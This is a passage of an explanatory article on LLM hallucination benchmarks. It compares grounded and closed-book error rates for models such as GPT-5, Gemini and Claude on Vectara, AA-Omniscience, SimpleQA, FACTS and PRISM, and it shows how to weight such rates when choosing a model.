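Anand compares Gemini 2.0 Flash's score of about 84% on FACTS Grounding, Google's test of answers based on documents, with its 29.9% on SimpleQA. He concludes that Google's models "hallucinate the majority of factual questions" despite their strong grounding. That doesn't follow, because the 70% of SimpleQA questions that Gemini didn't get right can include abstentions as well as wrong answers. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, got only 5.1% of SimpleQA right in 2024, but it answered 19.6% wrongly and abstained on most of the rest. SimpleQA's selection rule also makes it a poor sample of factual questions in general.

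### Reconciling GPT-5's two rates

More than half of the gap between GPT-5's two hallucination rates at high reasoning disappears even when the model's access to a source doesn't change.

| Comparison | Grounded | Closed-book | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as published | 1.4% | 82.1% | 80.7 points |
| Closed-book errors divided by all questions | 1.4% | about 49% | about 48 points |
| Vectara's newer articles and prompt | over 10% | about 49% | under 39 points |

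The second row changes only the denominator of the closed-book rate, from the questions GPT-5 failed to get right to all 6,000.

The third row uses GPT-5's result on Vectara's newer leaderboard, which still gives the model the whole article. The harder articles are arguably a fairer match for AA-Omniscience, whose questions are also meant to be hard. But the two tests share no scale of difficulty, so nobody can say whether summarizing a page from an electronics manual is as hard as answering a specialist legal question.

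The closed-book figure is almost 60 times the grounded one in the first row but less than five times in the last. The remaining gap of about 39 points still reflects several differences between the tests. Only one test gave GPT-5 a source, but the tests also differed in how freely it could choose its facts, how many facts each verdict covered and how the judge worked.

Separating the effect of the source would take one more run, in which GPT-5 answers the AA-Omniscience questions with a passage containing each answer in its prompt. Let $C$ be its closed-book error rate on those questions, $x$ its error rate on them with the passages, and $G$ its summarization rate. Then

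$$C - G = (C - x) + (x - G)$$

The first bracket is the effect of having the source, since the questions and the judge stay the same. The second covers everything else. With $C$ at 49% and $G$ at 10%, the two brackets add up to 39 points whatever $x$ is. If $x$ were 5%, the source would account for 44 points, and the other differences would offset 5 of them. If $x$ were 25%, the source would account for 24 points and the other differences for 15. Both values of $x$ are invented, and neither leaderboard includes the run needed to measure it.

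### How well do the rankings agree?

If both kinds of test measured the same underlying tendency, they would at least rank models in a similar order. The table gives five results from Vectara's original leaderboard and the first version of AA-Omniscience.

| Model | Summarization | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.5% | 40.8% |
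| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 4.9% | 86.2% |

The model with the lowest summarization rate has the highest closed-book rate. Spearman's rank correlation between the two sets of rates is −0.3, on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). This is very weak evidence. With five entries, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The five entries are not a random sample, two are the same model, and the closed-book results come from different dates.

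Still, scores on two parts of the same test can agree far more closely than this. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991. Closed-book rankings therefore hardly depend on which of the test's questions a model gets, so noise in that test is unlikely to explain large disagreements with other tests.

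### The same models on memory and on supplied premises

A better comparison comes from running many models through both kinds of task in one study. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested 24 models on 9,448 items, which they divided by the type of failure that each was meant to expose:

- knowledge errors, where the model has stored something false or outdated (1,933 items)
- missing knowledge, where it never stored the answer (2,078 items)
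- reasoning errors, where everything it needs is in the prompt (2,995 items)
- instruction errors, such as ignoring a required length or format (2,442 items)

Wu and colleagues designed PRISM partly in response to earlier benchmarks such as HALoGEN (2025), which covers both knowledge and reasoning errors but checks only the finished output. They argue that a failure on such a test does not show whether the model lacked a fact, reasoned badly or ignored an instruction.

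The next table shows five of the models, with each one's rank among all 24 in brackets.

| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% (1) | 6.4% (3) | 19.7% (2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% (6) | 5.6% (1) | 24.7% (6) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% (3) | 12.8% (19) | 17.2% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.3% (21) | 9.0% (14) | 21.6% (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.8% (17) | 6.2% (2) | 29.5% (14) |

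A model's rank on one kind of task helps predict its rank on another, but there are large exceptions. Over all 24 models, the published rates give a rank correlation of about 0.68 between knowledge errors and reasoning errors, and about 0.48 between missing knowledge and reasoning errors. Part of this agreement comes from small, old models such as Llama 3 8B, which did badly almost everywhere. Some models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, did well throughout. However, Gemini 3 Pro did best when the premises were in the prompt but came nineteenth on missing knowledge, and Llama 3.3 70B came second on missing knowledge but only fourteenth on reasoning.

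PRISM also reverses the usual gap. All 24 models had higher hallucination rates on the reasoning items than on the missing-knowledge items, and all but Gemini 2.5 Pro had higher rates on reasoning than on the knowledge-error items. But only about 37% of the reasoning items ask for a summary, a simplification or facts from a dialogue. The others include competition mathematics, code and logic puzzles, which are hard for reasons that have little to do with sources, so the result doesn't show that models do worse with a source than without one.

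Wu and colleagues also use the word "hallucination" very broadly. They define the rate as 100 minus a model's score, so a failed proof counts as much as an invented fact. Some of the knowledge items shown in the paper supply text that contradicts or misleads the model, so the knowledge set is not purely closed-book. PRISM therefore tests the same models on memory and on supplied premises, but comparing the two rates does not isolate the effect of access to a source.

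The paper's training experiment is better evidence that the abilities can vary separately. After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, its rate on mathematical reasoning fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, while its rate rose from 43.2% to 67.0% on knowledge errors and from 12.0% to 29.6% on missing knowledge. The experiment covers one small model and a narrow training set, but it compares two versions of the same model, so differences between companies' models do not affect the comparison.

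Researchers at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) also assessed how well 37 models avoided factual errors and stayed consistent with the context they were given. GPT-5's two modes ranked first and second overall. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* calls for developers to improve factual accuracy and faithfulness to context together. An overall rank is of limited use to someone who needs only one of these abilities, because quite different combinations of the two can produce the same rank.

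### Google's separate scores

Google's FACTS Leaderboard reports separate scores for four tests: answers based on a supplied document, closed-book questions, questions with web search, and questions about images. The table gives the accuracy of three models on the first three tests, as reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), a lightly edited AI-generated summary of Google's paper.

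| Model | Grounding | Closed-book | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

GPT-5 scored very slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on grounding but more than 20 points lower on closed-book questions. The three models' scores are within 8 points of one another on grounding but span 46 points on closed-book questions, so a reader who saw only the grounding scores would miss most of the difference between the models.

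On Vectara's and Artificial Analysis' leaderboards, hallucination rates are usually much higher in closed-book tests than in source-grounded ones. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored better from memory than from documents. The size of the gap, and even which setting looks worse, depends on how hard each task is and how strict its scoring is.

The search column doesn't measure the effect of search, because it comes from a separate set of questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43 points higher on the search test than on the closed-book one, but these scores don't show how it would have done on the closed-book questions with search.

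A model can have low accuracy without a high hallucination rate, because it may decline questions instead of answering them wrongly. GPT-5 declined about 13% of the closed-book questions and answered 64.3% of the rest correctly, so it was wrong on about 31% of the whole set. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45%. If Claude Opus 4.5 was similarly cautious, it declined many of the questions it didn't get right.

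Hacks/Hackers opens by saying that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. This comes from Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8%, the plain average of its results on four tests. It scored only 46.1% on the image test, and without that test its average would be 76.4%. Equal weighting is realistic only for someone who asks as many questions about images as about documents. The one-third figure also counts every abstention as a mistake.

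Scores from different editions of FACTS Grounding are not comparable. Anand reports about 84% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Hacks/Hackers reports a range of 62% to 74% for the models in the newer suite. It is unlikely that every leading model had become worse at using documents than the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a change in the test is a more likely explanation.

### Comparisons that work

Paired runs, such as OpenAI's biography test with browsing on and off, show what access to sources contributes on a particular set of questions.

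Anyone choosing a model needs a different comparison. They should measure its error rate separately for each kind of query it will face, then weight the rates by how common each kind is. The weights can change which model looks best. On the FACTS scores, GPT-5 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 0.6 points on documents and trails by 20.6 on recall. If a share $t$ of someone's queries depend on recall and the others on documents, Gemini has the higher expected score when

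$$20.6\,t > 0.6\,(1-t)$$

which is true whenever $t$ is more than about 3%. A newsroom tool that only ever answers from uploaded files would do equally well with either model, as a lead of 0.6 points is too small to matter. A tool that sometimes answers from memory would do better with Gemini, provided that its queries resemble those in the tests.

The same method gives an expected error rate for a product with retrieval. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the search finds sufficient context for 80% of queries and the model is wrong on 4% of them. For the other 20%, the context is insufficient and the model is wrong on 40%. The overall rate is

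$$0.80 \times 4\% + 0.20 \times 40\% = 3.2\% + 8.0\% = 11.2\%$$

The overall error rate is 11.2%, so someone who knew only the 4% or only the 40% would misjudge it badly. The queries with insufficient context are a fifth of the total but account for about 70% of the errors. Halving the error rate on them would lower the overall rate to 7.2%, while halving it on the other queries would lower the overall rate only to 9.6%. If the search found sufficient context for 60% of queries instead of 80%, the overall rate would rise to 18.4%.

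Published leaderboard rates are poor inputs for this calculation. With the same 80/20 split, GPT-5's original rates of 1.4% and 82.1% would give 17.5%. Replacing 82.1% with the share of all questions it got wrong, about 49%, would give 10.9%. Also replacing 1.4% with its rate on Vectara's newer articles would give more than 17.8%. None of these is a sound estimate, because each combines a rate of flawed summaries with a rate of wrong answers to expert questions. A closed-book rate is also the wrong figure for queries with insufficient context, since some models abstain less when they have passages to read, even unhelpful ones.

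A company can get better inputs by sampling real queries from its own records, labeling whether the retrieved text was sufficient for each, and having people check the answers. In the hypothetical example, a sample of 200 queries would contain about 40 with insufficient context, and the overall estimate of 11.2% would have a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. That is imprecise, but the estimate would describe the queries and documents the product handles.
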